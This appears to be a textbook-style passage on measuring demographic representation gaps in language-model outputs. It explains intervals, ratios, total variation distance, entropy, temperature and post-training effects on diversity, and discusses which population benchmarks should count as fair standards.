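Like the errors in the chi-square test, the gaps must add up to zero. Group A's surplus of 21 points therefore requires deficits in other groups, so one surplus and three deficits are not four separate findings. The other three groups have 19 stories between them. At the benchmark proportions of 20 to 15 to 5, about 9.5 of those would be about group B, 7.1 about C and 2.4 about D. The actual numbers are 8, 10 and 1, so group C has more than its share of the remaining stories despite its gap of −5. Differences of this size are not unusual in 19 stories (the p-value is about 0.33), so the simplest description of this model is that it writes too often about group A.

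### Intervals for a gap

A gap measured from 100 stories is an estimate, so it needs a confidence interval. If the benchmark is fixed, the auditor can calculate an interval for the group's share of the outputs and subtract the benchmark from both ends.

The textbook interval for a share, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, fails for rare groups. For one story in 100 it runs from −1% to 3%, and a share can't be negative. The Wilson interval avoids this by including every possible true share that is within 1.96 standard errors of the observed 1%, with the standard error calculated from that possible share instead of the observed one. If the true share were 5.4%, the standard error would be 2.27 points, and 1% would be almost exactly 1.96 standard errors too low, so 5.4% is the upper limit. The lower limit is 0.2%. Subtracting the 5% benchmark from both limits gives a gap of −4.8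 to +0.4 points.

| Group | Gap | 95% interval for the gap | Ratio | 95% interval for the ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | +21 | +12.2 to +27.5 | 1.35 | 1.20 to 1.46 |
| B | −12 | −15.9 to −5.0 | 0.40 | 0.21 to 0.75 |
| C | −5 | −9.5 to +2.4 | 0.67 | 0.37 to 1.16 |
| D | −4 | −4.8 to +0.4 | 0.20 | 0.04 to 1.09 |

Group D's true share of the stories might be as low as a twenty-fifth of its population share, or slightly higher than its population share. The precision of a ratio depends mainly on the number of outputs about the group, rather than on the total number of outputs. Estimating a ratio of 0.20 for group D to within a fifth of its value would take about 100 stories about the group, and so about 10,000 stories in total.

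These intervals assume that the stories are independent and the benchmark is exact. If the 100 stories came from ten prompts with a design effect of 3.7, they would give about as much information as 27 independent ones, and group A's interval would widen to roughly +3 to +32 points.

### Ratios in stories about Americans

Shieh and colleagues made the ratio their main measure of omission. They calculated Wilson intervals for it, treating the census shares as constants, and report the median over five models in each of three settings: school, work and personal relationships. In the neutral stories, the medians for racial minorities ranged from 0.22 for Middle Eastern and North African characters at work to 0.66 for Pacific Islanders at work. The medians for White characters ranged from 1.25 at school to 1.34 at work.

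The same ratio can mean different gaps in percentage points, depending on the group's population share. The census share for White people is 59.3%, so a White ratio of 1.25 to 1.34 is a surplus of 15 to 20 points. Pacific Islanders are about 0.4% of the US population, so a ratio of 0.66 is a deficit of about 0.14 points. The neutral value for the White ratio is also 1.08 rather than 1, because the name table is 63.9% White on average and would give that ratio to characters with the same names as Florida's voters.

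When a group's benchmark share is small, a small error in it can change the ratio a lot. The census had no separate category for Middle Eastern and North African people, so Shieh and colleagues used the group's share of living people with Wikipedia pages, which they counted as 3.8%. A ratio of 0.22 therefore means about 0.8% of characters. If the group were 1% of the population the stories describe, the ratio would be about 0.8. The benchmarks for couples are even less reliable. The median ratio for couples of two non-binary people was 0.04, against a benchmark of 0.67%. The researchers got that benchmark by dividing the survey respondents who described their sexual orientation as "something else" equally among three types of couple. If the true figure were 0.1%, the ratio would be about 0.27. With either benchmark, the deficit is less than one percentage point.

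A median ratio below 1 can also hide a model that overrepresents the group. The median ratio for non-binary characters was 0.10, but ChatGPT 3.5 made 3.9% of its characters at school non-binary, more than twice the benchmark of 1.7%.

An error in the share of stories, which is the ratio's numerator, matters just as much. *Representational Harms in LLM-Generated Narratives Against Global Majority Nationalities* (Nguyen, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) searches the same 500,000 stories for characters' nationalities. It reports that 1.8% of the neutral stories portray immigrants, while 14.3% of people in the United States were born abroad. But the 1.8% is 210 stories out of the 11,830 that mention a foreign country, usually for its food, language or holidays. Out of all 250,000 neutral stories, the share is 0.08%. Correcting the share moves the gap only from −12.5 to −14.2 points but cuts the ratio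 from about 0.13 to 0.006. Neither share is cleanly comparable with the foreign-born share, because the 210 stories include a cook "of Mexican heritage" who may have been born in the United States and leave out immigrants whose origin the story never mentions.

Ratios can also compare two roles within the same stories, without population figures. In stories where one character helps another, Nguyen and colleagues found 8,919 references to foreign nationalities among the characters receiving help and 145 among those giving it, a ratio of 61.5. If the references were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be about 52 to 72. Shieh and colleagues found that Claude 2.0 used the name Juan for a struggling student 1,380 times and for a star student once. That ratio of 1,380 depends on a single star-student story, and even if the stories were independent, the interval would run from about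 250 to more than 50,000. Juan was overwhelmingly a struggling student, but the exact ratio is too uncertain to quote.

### One number for the whole mix

An auditor comparing models often wants one number per model. Total variation distance is the easiest to interpret. Avital, Kontorovich and colleagues (2026), in *Total Variation Distance between Product Distributions*, define it as the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Here an event is any combination of groups. The largest difference is for group A alone, which has 81% of the stories and 60% of the population, so the distance is 21 points. Adding up the gaps without their signs and halving the total gives the same answer:

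(21 + 12 + 5 + 4) / 2 = 21.

The distance is the smallest percentage of stories that would have to change group for the mix to match the benchmark. It also measures how easily someone could tell the model's characters from real people by group alone. Suppose a judge is told only a character's group and must guess whether the character came from the model or the population, when both are equally likely. The best strategy is to guess "model" for group A and "population" for the rest. This is right 60.5% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

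The effect size w, used earlier to plan sample sizes, is 0.44 for the same stories. Because it divides each squared gap by the benchmark share, it gives extra weight to gaps in small groups. The other model in the chi-square example, which wrote 61, 16, 9 and 14 stories about the four groups, shows how much this weighting matters:

| Measure | 81, 8, 10, 1 | 61, 16, 9, 14 | Question it answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
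| Largest gap | +21 (A) | +9 (D) | How many stories in 100 did one group gain or lose? |
| Most extreme ratio | 0.20 (D) | 2.80 (D) | How large is the change relative to a group's proper share? |
| Effect size w | 0.44 | 0.44 | How easily would a chi-square test detect the mismatch? |
| Total variation distance | 21 points | 10 points | How many stories in 100 would have to change group? |

The two models have the same w, though one would need twice as many changes as the other. Neither w nor the distance shows which groups are involved, so they can supplement the table of gaps but not replace it.

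Both measures are also biased upwards in small samples, because they can't be negative and chance pushes them above zero. In batches of 100 stories, a perfectly representative model would have an average distance of about six points and an average w of about 0.16. Ranking models on different sample sizes therefore tends to favor those with more outputs.

### Gaps across 41 occupations

An audit with many prompts produces many tables of gaps, and how researchers combine them can matter as much as the gaps themselves. The clearest example is the persona audit by van der Linden and colleagues, which also circulated as *Race and Gender in LLM-Generated Personas* (2025). They asked GPT-4, Gemini 2.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral-medium for profiles of American workers in 41 occupations. They chose occupations that matched earlier audits of image search and employed at least 50,000 people each. The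 prompt gave only the job title and country, and the model had to fill in seven fields: name, age, gender, ethnicity, salary, motivations and biography. They report over 1.5 million personas in total, but the numbers they give for each occupation add up to about 1.27 million.

The audit found an average deficit of 9 percentage points for Black workers and an average gap of 31 points for White workers, though double counting inflates the White figure. Van der Linden and colleagues point out that the 9 points are a far larger fraction of the Black share than the 31 points are of the White share.

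As in the image-search study, an average gap can hide exaggeration. A model that turned 20% women into 5% and 80% into 95% would have an average gap of zero. To separate exaggeration from a uniform shift, van der Linden and colleagues fitted a curve of the form

ln(q / (1 − q)) = α + β(p − m),

where p is a group's official share of an occupation, q is its share of the generated profiles, and m is its official share in the median occupation. The left side is the logit, which stretches the scale from 0 to 1 so that predicted shares never leave it. At the median occupation p equals m, so α alone determines the predicted share there, and comparing that share with m gives the shift. The slope β determines how sharply the generated share rises as the official share rises.

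For women, with all four models pooled, α is −0.85 and β is 13.26. In the median occupation, where women hold 36% of the jobs, the curve predicts 30%. It predicts about 3% where women hold 15% of the jobs, and 99% where they hold 80%. The S-shaped curve exaggerates existing imbalances, and in these last two cases the minority sex nearly disappears.

The pooled curve for Black workers predicts a generated share of 0.3% at the median occupation, where the official share is about 11%, and only 5% where the official share is 25%. Because the generated share rises more slowly than the official share, the researchers' scheme classes this as "stereotype reduction", but they warn that it reflects near-erasure rather than balance.

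### How the summary changes the sign

Women are modestly over-represented in the audit on average, but they are 6.1 points below their official share in the pooled regression. These results are compatible because the average covers every occupation, while the regression figure describes one point on a curve. Suppose three occupations have 10%, 36% and 70% women, and a model generates 0%, 30% and 95% women. The gaps are −10, −6 and +25 points, which average +3, even though women are under-represented by six points in the middle occupation.

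The choice of regression matters too. The published coefficients give these shifts for women at the median occupation, in percentage points:

| Model | Raw regression | Robust regression |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | +10.6 | +10.7 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | +9.8 | +9.1 |
| Mistral-medium | +10.3 | +6.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 | +1.4 | −7.6 |

Every raw estimate is positive, and so are three of the four robust ones. The pooled figure of −6.1 comes from a robust regression and is close to Gemini's result but far from the other three. A reader who saw only the pooled table would conclude that the models write too few women in a typical occupation, although three of the four write too many.

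The results for Asian workers also depend on the measure. The average gap is +12 percentage points, but in the robust regressions, Asian workers are slightly below their official share at the median occupation for every model except Gemini. A few very large surpluses, such as +82 points for DeepSeek's librarians, raise the average but have little effect on the typical occupation.

### What the regression's p-values test

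The published p-values for women and every other group come from testing α against a share of 50% instead of the official share. The table repeats the test against the median occupation's official share, calculated from the published shifts.

| Group (GPT-4, raw) | Predicted share | Official share | Published p-value, against 50% | P-value against the official share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
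| Women | 46.6% | 36% | 0.545 | about 0.05 |
| White | 51.0% | 79% | 0.847 | below one in a million |
| Asian | 3.1% | 4.4% | about 3 in 10²⁹ | about 0.25 |

The published p-values are nearly the reverse of what a reader would want. White workers are about 28 points below their official share, but their result is not significant because their share in the model's output, 51%, is close to half. The result for Asian workers is highly significant only because they are a small minority in most occupations, both in the model's output and in reality.

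The slopes have the same problem, because their published p-values match a test of whether β is 1. On this scale, a model that reproduced the official share of women in every occupation would have a β of roughly 4 to 5, so a slope well above 1 doesn't by itself show exaggeration. The raw slopes for women are 10.1 for GPT-4, 9.6 for Mistral and 11.5 for DeepSeek, all more than two standard errors above 5. Gemini's is 4.7, within the range expected of an accurate model, even though its published p-value is below 0.0001. The claim that models exaggerate the gender divide therefore holds for three of the four.

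### Choosing a threshold

With enough outputs, every gap is statistically significant, so an auditor must also decide how large a gap has to be to matter. An auditor who uses an equivalence test, such as those in *Kernel Tests of Equivalence* (Liu and Gandy, 2026), must set this tolerance in advance and state which measure it applies to. Bastian and colleagues list several distances from earlier equivalence tests, including Euclidean distance and a smoothed version of total variation, and a tolerance of 0.15 means something different in each.

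There is no formula for choosing the threshold, but a choice can be justified in several ways. The threshold should be larger than the plausible error in the benchmark, which is a point or two for large groups in the US census and perhaps ten for some Indian caste categories. It can reflect the scale of use. If a service generates a million stories, a gap of −4 points means 40,000 fewer stories about group D than the benchmark implies. It can also be based on evidence about how gaps affect readers, although there is little. In the image-search experiment by Kay and colleagues, a change of 100 points in the pictures moved viewers' estimates by about seven points. If the effect is proportional, a 20-point gap would move them by little more than one point.

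A single threshold in percentage points fails for small groups, because a group's shortfall can't exceed its own share. Van der Linden and colleagues grade shifts with cut-offs at 0.5, 3 and 10 points. Asian workers' official share at the median occupation is 4.4%, so no shortfall there could reach the 10 points needed for the top grade. Mistral predicts a share of 0.3%, which is more than nine-tenths below the official figure, but the shift of −4.1 points falls in the middle grade. The 20-point threshold in the audit of invented patients can't flag a shortfall in any group with a share below 20%.

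Pairing a gap with a ratio solves this. An auditor might decide in advance that a mismatch matters if the gap exceeds ten points in either direction or if a group has less than half its benchmark share. In the example with four groups, A, B and D each meet one of these criteria and C meets neither. Once the intervals are considered, the result is clear only for group A among those three, because its whole interval, +12.2 to +27.5, lies beyond ten points. Group B is significantly below its benchmark, but its gap could be as small as five points and its ratio as high as 0.75, so the shortfall may not be large enough to count. Group D's ratio could be anything from 0.04 to 1.09, so the auditor would need more stories before deciding.

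## Why outputs concentrate on one group

Two faults can produce the same gap from the population shares. A model may have the wrong proportions for each group, or it may have roughly the right proportions but produce the most typical case too often. Suppose 60% of the people in a profession are women. A model with the wrong proportions might give each character a 90% chance of being a woman. A repetitive model might have learned the 60–40 split correctly but favor the more common gender so strongly that 90% of its characters are women. Both models have a gap of +30 points, and a chi-square test can't distinguish them. If the repetitive model always chose the more common gender, all of its characters would be women.

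Results from another profession can help distinguish a repetitive model, which overproduces the most common group, from one that learned the wrong proportions. In a profession where 40% of workers are women, the repetitive model would generate women in only about 10% of its outputs, because men are the larger group. A model with the wrong proportions could overstate or understate women's share. The remedies also differ, because correcting the training text would not be enough for a repetitive model, which would exaggerate even an accurate split.

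### How temperature sharpens a choice

A low temperature is the simplest cause of repetition. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so they add up to 1. At a temperature of 0.5 the power is 2, so probabilities of 0.60 and 0.40 become 0.36 and 0.16, which rescale to 0.69 and 0.31.

| Temperature | Favored group | Other group |
| --- | --- | --- |
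| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 31% |
| 0.2 | 88% | 12% |
| 0.1 | 98% | 2% |

This calculation assumes that each group has only one word. In a story, the group often follows from a name, and one group's probability may be spread over many names. A low temperature favors the most probable name, which may not belong to the most probable group. Suppose group A has 60% of the probability, divided equally among six names, and group B has 40%, all on one name. A temperature of 0.5 squares each probability before rescaling, so each A name gets 0.10² = 0.01 and the B name gets 0.40² = 0.16. Group A's share falls from 60% to 0.06/0.22, or 27%.

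Seth and colleagues ran GPT-4 Turbo at a temperature of 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, so temperature alone can't explain the excess of General Castes. The excess must already have been present in those probabilities.

### Entropy in the persona audit

Entropy measures how evenly outputs are spread over the groups. For shares p₁ to pₖ it is

H = −(the sum over all groups of p × log₂ p).

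With two groups, a 50–50 split has an entropy of 1, the maximum. A 60–40 split has 0.97, a 90–10 split has 0.47, and a model that always gives the same group has 0. With four groups the maximum is 2.

Van der Linden and colleagues calculated the entropy of the profiles for each of their 41 occupations and the share of profiles in the most common group. The table gives the median share.

| Model | Commonest gender | Commonest racial or ethnic group |
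| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Mistral-medium | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| GPT-4 | 0.99 | 0.79 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 0.89 | 0.62 |

DeepSeek and Mistral each gave every profile in a typical occupation the same gender. Average gender entropy was 0.15 for Mistral, 0.30 for GPT-4 and 0.45 for Gemini, compared with 0.66 in the real workforce. An entropy of 0.66 corresponds to a split of about 83–17, and 0.15 to about 98–2.

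Gemini's racial results show the opposite fault. Its average racial entropy was 1.26, close to the 1.32 in workforce data, while the other three models had between 0.62 and 0.83. Yet its predicted White share at the median occupation was 44 percentage points below the official share. Double counting of Hispanic workers explains some of that gap, but probably well under half. Entropy can't detect this error because it ignores which group has which share, so 90% women and 10% men has the same entropy as 10% women and 90% men.

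Even Gemini was repetitive in some jobs, making 99.9% of its housekeepers and 96.0% of its cooks Hispanic. About half of real American housekeepers are Hispanic, so a model that repeated the largest group would produce the housekeeper result.

Repeating the real majority can't explain every case, however. In 27 of the 164 combinations of model and occupation, the majority gender in the profiles was the minority gender in the workforce. Twenty of these reversals gave women the majority in a male-dominated job, and seven gave men the majority in a female-dominated one. Women are 23% of American chefs, but they made up 59% to 100% of the chefs in the profiles, depending on which of the four models wrote them.

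Gemini had ten of the reversals. Women were 78% of the engineers it generated, compared with 15% of real engineers. Its gender split was more even than the workforce's, with an entropy of 0.76 against 0.61, but its share of women was 63 percentage points above the real share. Van der Linden and colleagues suspect that companies' efforts to increase diversity overcorrected the gender balance, though their audit did not test this.

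### When the typical case isn't the commonest

Medical cases suggest another way a model can favor the wrong group. Docking and colleagues read the reasoning traces (intermediate steps) that DeepSeek-R1 wrote for a random sample of 20 patients it had invented. Where the traces covered the choice of a patient's race or gender, they contained associations with the disease, in phrases such as "more prevalent in", but no actual figures.

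A disease can be more prevalent in a group that still accounts for a minority of patients. Suppose Black people are 13% of a population and have three times everyone else's risk of a disease. Their share of the patients is

(0.13 × 3) / (0.13 × 3 + 0.87 × 1) = 0.31.

A model that generated a Black patient every time because the disease is "more prevalent" in Black people would have a gap of +69 points. The association would be true, but relying on it would produce a textbook case instead of a representative one. A teacher who needs one memorable patient for a lesson may prefer the textbook case, although a thousand such patients would misrepresent who has the disease.

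Docking and colleagues suggest that writing out the associations may also strengthen them, which could explain why the reasoning models had larger gaps than GPT-4. Twenty traces are too few to establish this, and a written explanation may not show what determined the choice. A direct test would compare the patients the same model generates with and without reasoning.

Fewer than 0.1% of pairs of cases were near-duplicates, and pairs averaged 0.35 on a measure of shared vocabulary that runs from 0 to 1. A collection can therefore look varied to a reader and still contain mostly one group.

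### Does the winner take all?

Seth and colleagues propose a "winner-takes-all" pattern, in which even a slight lead in the training text gives a group nearly all the outputs. The near-absence of Muslims from the Uttar Pradesh stories fits this idea. The researchers point out that Wikipedia and other common training sources contain plenty of text by and about Indian Muslims, so a lack of material is an unlikely explanation.

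But they did not measure the training data, and they acknowledge that good information about it was unavailable. Even if the data included plenty of text about Muslims, Muslims could appear in only a small fraction of its text about births and weddings in Uttar Pradesh. If 97% of that text were about Hindus, a model could produce the same stories just by matching that proportion.

The caste results have the same ambiguity, because different combinations of training share and amplification can produce the same output share. In Uttar Pradesh, 76% of the baseline birth stories were about General Castes. If the choice were between General Castes and everyone else, this result could come from a training share of 76% with no amplification, 64% if the model squared the probabilities, or 57% if it raised them to the fourth power.

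Caste also fits the phrase "winner-takes-all" less well than religion does, because the General Caste share of the baseline stories ranged from 28% to 84%. General Castes are not the largest group in any of the four states, so population shares cannot explain any lead they had in the stories.

Seth and colleagues' explanation, that models tend to generate whatever is statistically most likely, is also incomplete. At a temperature of 1, the software picks each word at random according to its probability instead of always taking the most likely one. Pretraining, the first stage of training, doesn't reward exaggeration either. It scores a model by the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the word that came next, so a model scores highest by matching the text. If 60% of sentences continue with "he" and 40% with "she", a model that gives "he" 60% averages −0.67, while one that gives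 it 99% averages −1.85. Any systematic exaggeration is therefore more likely to come from imperfect learning or later training.

### Loss of variety after pretraining

Post-training is the later training that turns a model that continues text (a base model) into an assistant that answers requests. It usually starts with fine-tuning on example answers, followed by preference training, which makes the kinds of answers people prefer more probable. Developers also train many recent models on tasks whose answers a program can check.

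Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, explain how preference training could have the same effect as a low temperature. They assume that people reward an answer partly for its quality and partly for being familiar, with familiarity measured by the logarithm of its probability under the base model. The weight on familiarity is α. Training also includes a penalty, with weight β, for moving away from the base model. Among equally good answers, the best solution to this problem is

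new probability ∝ (old probability)^γ, where γ = 1 + α/β.

This is the temperature formula with T = 1/γ. If α were 0.5 and β were 0.1, γ would be 6, and a 60–40 choice between two equally good characters would become 92–8, even at a temperature setting of 1.

To check whether people prefer familiar text, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had judged equally correct. The raters tended to find the more familiar answer more helpful, with an estimated α of 0.57 or 0.65 depending on the base model. These estimates support the direction of the effect but not its size, because they use the average log-probability per token (a word or part of one) and can't be used directly in the formula for whole answers.

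The same paper followed one family of models, Tulu 3, through its stages of training. The researchers asked each version for poems and scored how much the poems differed in meaning, from 0% to 100%. The base model scored 45.4%, the fine-tuned model 20.8%, and the model after preference training 10.8%. Preference training roughly halved the remaining variety, but fine-tuning had already caused a larger drop in percentage points. Fine-tuning doesn't use people's preferences between answers, so familiarity bias can't be the whole cause.

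Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, tested versions of the open model Olmo 3 on 15 tasks and found that when diversity collapses depends on the training data. The table shows how much the variety of meaning changed at each stage, in percentage points, with the base model's variety set at 100%.

| Version | Fine-tuning | Preference training | Practice on checkable tasks | Variety left |
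| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Think, which reasons first | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct, which answers directly | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |

The Think version learned from the answers of only two other models, while the Instruct version learned from examples from a wider range of sources. Versions trained on practice tasks directly after pretraining kept 93% of the variety on average.

For creative writing, 16 stories from the base model contained the equivalent of 6.9 distinct ones, and 16 from either finished version contained about 2.6. The finished versions' stories had a more varied vocabulary, and a language model acting as judge preferred them more than 97% of the time. All the tests used a temperature of 0.6, which by itself reduces variety but was the same at every stage.

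Karouzos and colleagues also made the Think version skip its reasoning. Variety did not recover, though it increased slightly in creative writing. This is evidence against reasoning being the main cause of repetition in that model, but the study measured differences in meaning and did not count social groups.

*Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (2026) prompted successive versions of Olmo 3 for stories about people with a given job and education, without specifying gender. Each stage of post-training raised the odds of a female character. Women made up a larger share of the characters than of the US labor force, except in heavily male-dominated occupations. Sharpening alone would have pushed each occupation toward the gender the base model already favored, so the general shift toward women suggests that post-training also changed the proportions.

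The same study measured the fine-tuning text and found only 7.7% more female words than male ones, which it judged too little to explain the shift. The Indian audit lacks this kind of evidence. The finding suggests that output can exaggerate an imbalance in the training data, but the measurement covers only the fine-tuning text, and the preference data may also have contributed.

### Asking for the distribution

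A model that repeats itself because of how it chooses a single answer may still give accurate proportions when asked for them. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, told OpenAI's GPT-4o to choose A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time. It chose A in all 200 separate requests at a temperature of 1, but correctly gave 70% and 30% when asked to describe the distribution.

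Raising the temperature can't correct such an extreme imbalance. For some targets, the model's most probable answer was more than a million times as probable as the next one. A 70–30 split would then require a temperature of about 17, but OpenAI's maximum is 2. Post-training made the problem worse here too. In the OLMo 2 family, the average total variation distance from the requested shares rose at every stage, from 24 percentage points for the base model to 44 for the final one.

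Jang and colleagues then used 100 questions from Pew Research Center surveys. Answers from 100 simulated respondents per question differed from the real distribution by 46 points on average. When they asked for the whole distribution in a single request, the result came within 22 points. Matching the simulated respondents to the people Pew had interviewed did not help, so the choice of respondents was not the main problem.

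An auditor could use the same comparison to investigate a gap. If a model estimates that General Castes are 20% of a state's people but puts them in 76% of its stories, a wrong population estimate isn't the cause. This wouldn't prove that repetition is the cause, because the model may have learned the census figure from an encyclopedia and the usual characters in a wedding story from fiction, where General Castes might be 76% of the characters. Asking the model to estimate the shares in stories would be a closer test, but nobody could check that estimate without the training data.

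Zhang and colleagues asked Claude 4 Sonnet for US states with a probability for each. The probabilities, averaged over ten trials, were close to how often the states appear in RedPajama, an open collection of training text. When asked for one state at a time, the model kept naming the same few, such as California and Texas. RedPajama only stands in for Claude's own training text, but the result is a clearer case of repetition than the caste stories because it can be compared with a measured distribution.

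One recommended method, verbalized sampling, is to ask for several answers with their probabilities. Across 40 questions with at least 20 correct answers each, 100 single requests produced 10% of the correct answers on average. Asking for 20 answers at a time produced 64%, and adding probabilities raised this only to 67%. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) likewise found that the probabilities added little. In one comparison, 100 answers from GPT-4o covered 93% of the possibilities with a plain request for a list and 87% with verbalized sampling. The main benefit seems to come from requesting many answers together. However, most users ask for one story, so an auditor who requested many at once would be measuring a different task.

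Another approach keeps one answer per request but gives the model a source of variation. Sakana AI's *String Seed of Thought* has the model write a random string and then use that string to determine its choice. This brought DeepSeek-R1 close to true random sampling. Jang and colleagues had less success when they asked GPT-4o to work through a sampling procedure step by step, because the random number it started from was skewed. GPT-4o gave 42 in 78% of requests for a random whole number from 1 to 100.

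Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, changed the training instead. Ordinary training scores each answer separately, so it can't penalize a model for giving a good answer too often. Their method collects a batch of answers and gives each one a reward of

2 × (target share − share among the other answers in the batch).

If the target is 60–40 and the model's other answers split 80–20, another answer from the overrepresented group gets a score of −0.4 and one from the underrepresented group gets +0.4. Before training with this method, the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B gave heads a probability of 67.8% for a coin that should land heads 0.5% of the time. Training reduced this to 4.1%, still about eight times the target. The method needs a target distribution, so anyone using it to correct the mix of fictional characters would first have to decide what the shares should be.

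## When a gap from population shares counts as bias

Choosing what the shares should be is a moral and practical decision, and statistics alone can't settle it. An auditor who calls a model biased because its characters differ from a census is relying on three premises:

1. The model's outputs contain social groups in certain shares.
2. The benchmark is the right standard for this use of the model.
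3. Departures from the benchmark harm or mislead someone.

Sampling, coding and testing can establish only premise 1. Whether the conclusion also requires the other two depends on what "bias" means. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), which introduced the evaluation suite HELM, defines social bias as "a systematic asymmetry in language choice". By that definition, a real gap from a stated reference is a bias even if it harms nobody. Kay and colleagues define bias as systematic and unfair treatment, and a gap alone can't establish unfairness. Readers can easily take a finding of bias in the first sense as a claim of unfairness.

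### Why treat the population as the standard?

The main objection to premise 2 is that official figures reflect the results of past discrimination, so a model that matches them repeats those results. Van der Linden and colleagues accept that this applies to their own benchmark. They treat labor statistics as a description of the American workforce, not a norm, and warn that reproducing them accurately can make existing inequities look natural. On their view, a model's output can match the workforce and still be unfair, or differ from it without being harmful.

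Shieh and colleagues use census shares as a minimum. A model that under-represents an underserved group relative to the census fails whether fairness means matching the census or deliberately over-representing such groups, so the auditor doesn't have to choose between those standards.

This works only for groups the auditor has already identified as underserved, because a surplus for some groups requires a deficit for others. It also conflicts with accuracy about particular jobs. In Shieh and colleagues' figures for 2022, Hispanic people are 19.1% of the US population but 6.5% of lawyers. A model that matched the legal profession exactly would have a representation ratio of 0.34 for Hispanic people against the census and would fail the minimum.

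A more cautious reply is to report the gap without endorsing the reference. *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data* (2026) does this, stating that its distances are relative to the chosen reference and don't imply that the reference is the truth. That is enough to call the gap bias in the neutral sense, but anyone who calls the model unfair still has to defend the reference as a standard.

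### Who is harmed or misled?

A skeptic can object to premise 3 on the grounds that readers know the stories are invented, see only a few of them, and have many other sources of information about the world. The image-search experiment by Kay and colleagues supports this objection up to a point, because the pictures changed viewers' estimates only slightly.

Kay and colleagues answer with cultivation theory, which was developed for television and holds that repeated exposure gradually shapes what viewers believe about the world. Many small effects could add up, but their experiment didn't test this. *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* provides stronger evidence that generated text can influence judgment. Text from GPT-3.5 amplified, neutralized or reversed people's stereotyped judgments about gender, but the researchers had designed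 the prompts to produce each kind of text. Although the experiment shows that generated text can persuade people about a character, it doesn't show that a surplus of male characters in ordinary stories has the same effect.

The case for premise 3 is stronger when someone treats the outputs as data. Suppose a company uses the 100 characters from groups A, B, C and D as substitute survey respondents. Group A has 81% of the characters and 60% of the population, and the total variation distance is 21 points. The study of synthetic persona data shows that if the synthetic members of each group answer as the real ones would, the wrong mix can shift the percentage answering "yes" by at most that distance. The error reaches 21 points only if everyone in group A answers "yes" and everyone else answers "no". If 60% of group A and 40% of the others answer "yes", the true figure is

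0.60 × 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.40 = 52%,

and the company would get

0.81 × 0.60 + 0.19 × 0.40 = 56.2%.

A 21-point gap in representation would throw off the company's estimate by about four points on this question. If the synthetic members of a group also answer differently from the real ones, the error can exceed the limit.

### Rival standards

The same count can be a surplus, a deficit or a match, depending on the share it is compared with. Suppose 70% of the American nurses in a model's output are women, compared with 75% of the nurses in its training text. These two percentages are invented, but the workforce and population figures are real.

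| Standard | Target share of women | Gap, in points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Real nurses | 88% | −18 |
| The whole population | 51% | +19 |
| Equal shares | 50% | +20 |
| Training text | 75% | −5 |

HELM uses equal shares by default, though its metrics allow other references. It counts words associated with each group and measures how far the counts are from an even split. In its own illustration, five male terms and two female ones give

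½ × (|2/7 − ½| + |5/7 − ½|) = 0.214,

which is the total variation distance from 50–50. Equal shares need no census and don't reproduce past exclusion. But a model that gave nurses their real gender balance would score about 0.38 if its word counts followed the same split, and the worst possible score for two groups is 0.5.

Equal shares also depend on how the auditor divides people into groups. With four religions, each gets a target of 25%. If the auditor lists Catholics and Protestants separately, there are five categories, and the combined Christian target rises to 40% although neither the population nor the model has changed.

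Some researchers use equal shares only because they have no better figures. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) compares the gender shares in a test collection with those in the population, but uses equal shares for ability, age and body type, citing a lack of reliable population statistics. This is surprising for age, which censuses record in detail. Missing data may be a practical reason to use equal shares, but it doesn't show that they are fair.

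Comparing generated text with the training text, rather than with population shares, tests whether the model exaggerated what it learned. This helps to locate the cause of a gap, but a match with the training text doesn't excuse the gap. Kay and colleagues make the same point about search engines, which can reproduce society's biases by faithfully indexing biased material.

The remaining option is to work out the shares from the purpose of the outputs. This is the most defensible standard in principle, provided the auditor states the purpose before collecting the outputs.

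### Stereotype, reality and balance

Kay and colleagues describe three patterns that a search engine designer could aim for. For an occupation with 15% women, the results might show 5% women under a stereotype pattern, 15% under a reality pattern and 50% under a balanced pattern.

The argument for the stereotype pattern is that users like it. In one experiment, participants rated a page of results more highly when its majority gender matched the occupation's, and they tended to pick an image of that gender to illustrate the job. But results that exaggerate the gender imbalance could make people's beliefs less accurate and discourage them from careers they might otherwise choose.

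The reality pattern would have required only small changes to the 2013 search results and would probably have had little effect on their ratings. It might also improve people's estimates, though these were already good, since the real shares of women accounted for about 72% of the variation in participants' first guesses. Its weakness is the objection to premise 2, that results which accurately reflect an unequal workforce still show inequality.

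Kay and colleagues expected balanced results to seem worse to users at first. They suggest that such results might eventually weaken the stereotype, and therefore the preference for stereotyped images, but this long-term effect is untested. They declined to recommend any of the three patterns, but argued that designers choose among them even if they don't intend to.

### Patients for medical students

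When a medical school uses invented patients to teach students how common a disease is in each group, the right standard is the mix of real patients. A student who learns the wrong rates may misjudge who is likely to have the disease.

The school might instead want students to recognize the disease in anyone. Suppose 5% of the real patients are Asian. A student who studies ten representative cases has a 60% chance of never seeing an Asian patient. A set with equal numbers from four groups would serve this purpose better, even though it would have a gap of +20 points for Asian patients, as long as the teacher explained that the mix was artificial.

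GPT-4's sarcoidosis patients, almost all of whom were Black, would serve neither purpose. Students would come to think that the disease almost never affects people of other races, and would get hardly any practice recognizing it in them.

### One children's story

If a parent asks for a bedtime story about a child who finds a dragon, the model's choice of group for the hero isn't evidence of bias, because a single character can't match population shares. If the parent asks for a hero like their own daughter, population shares are irrelevant and the model should follow the request.

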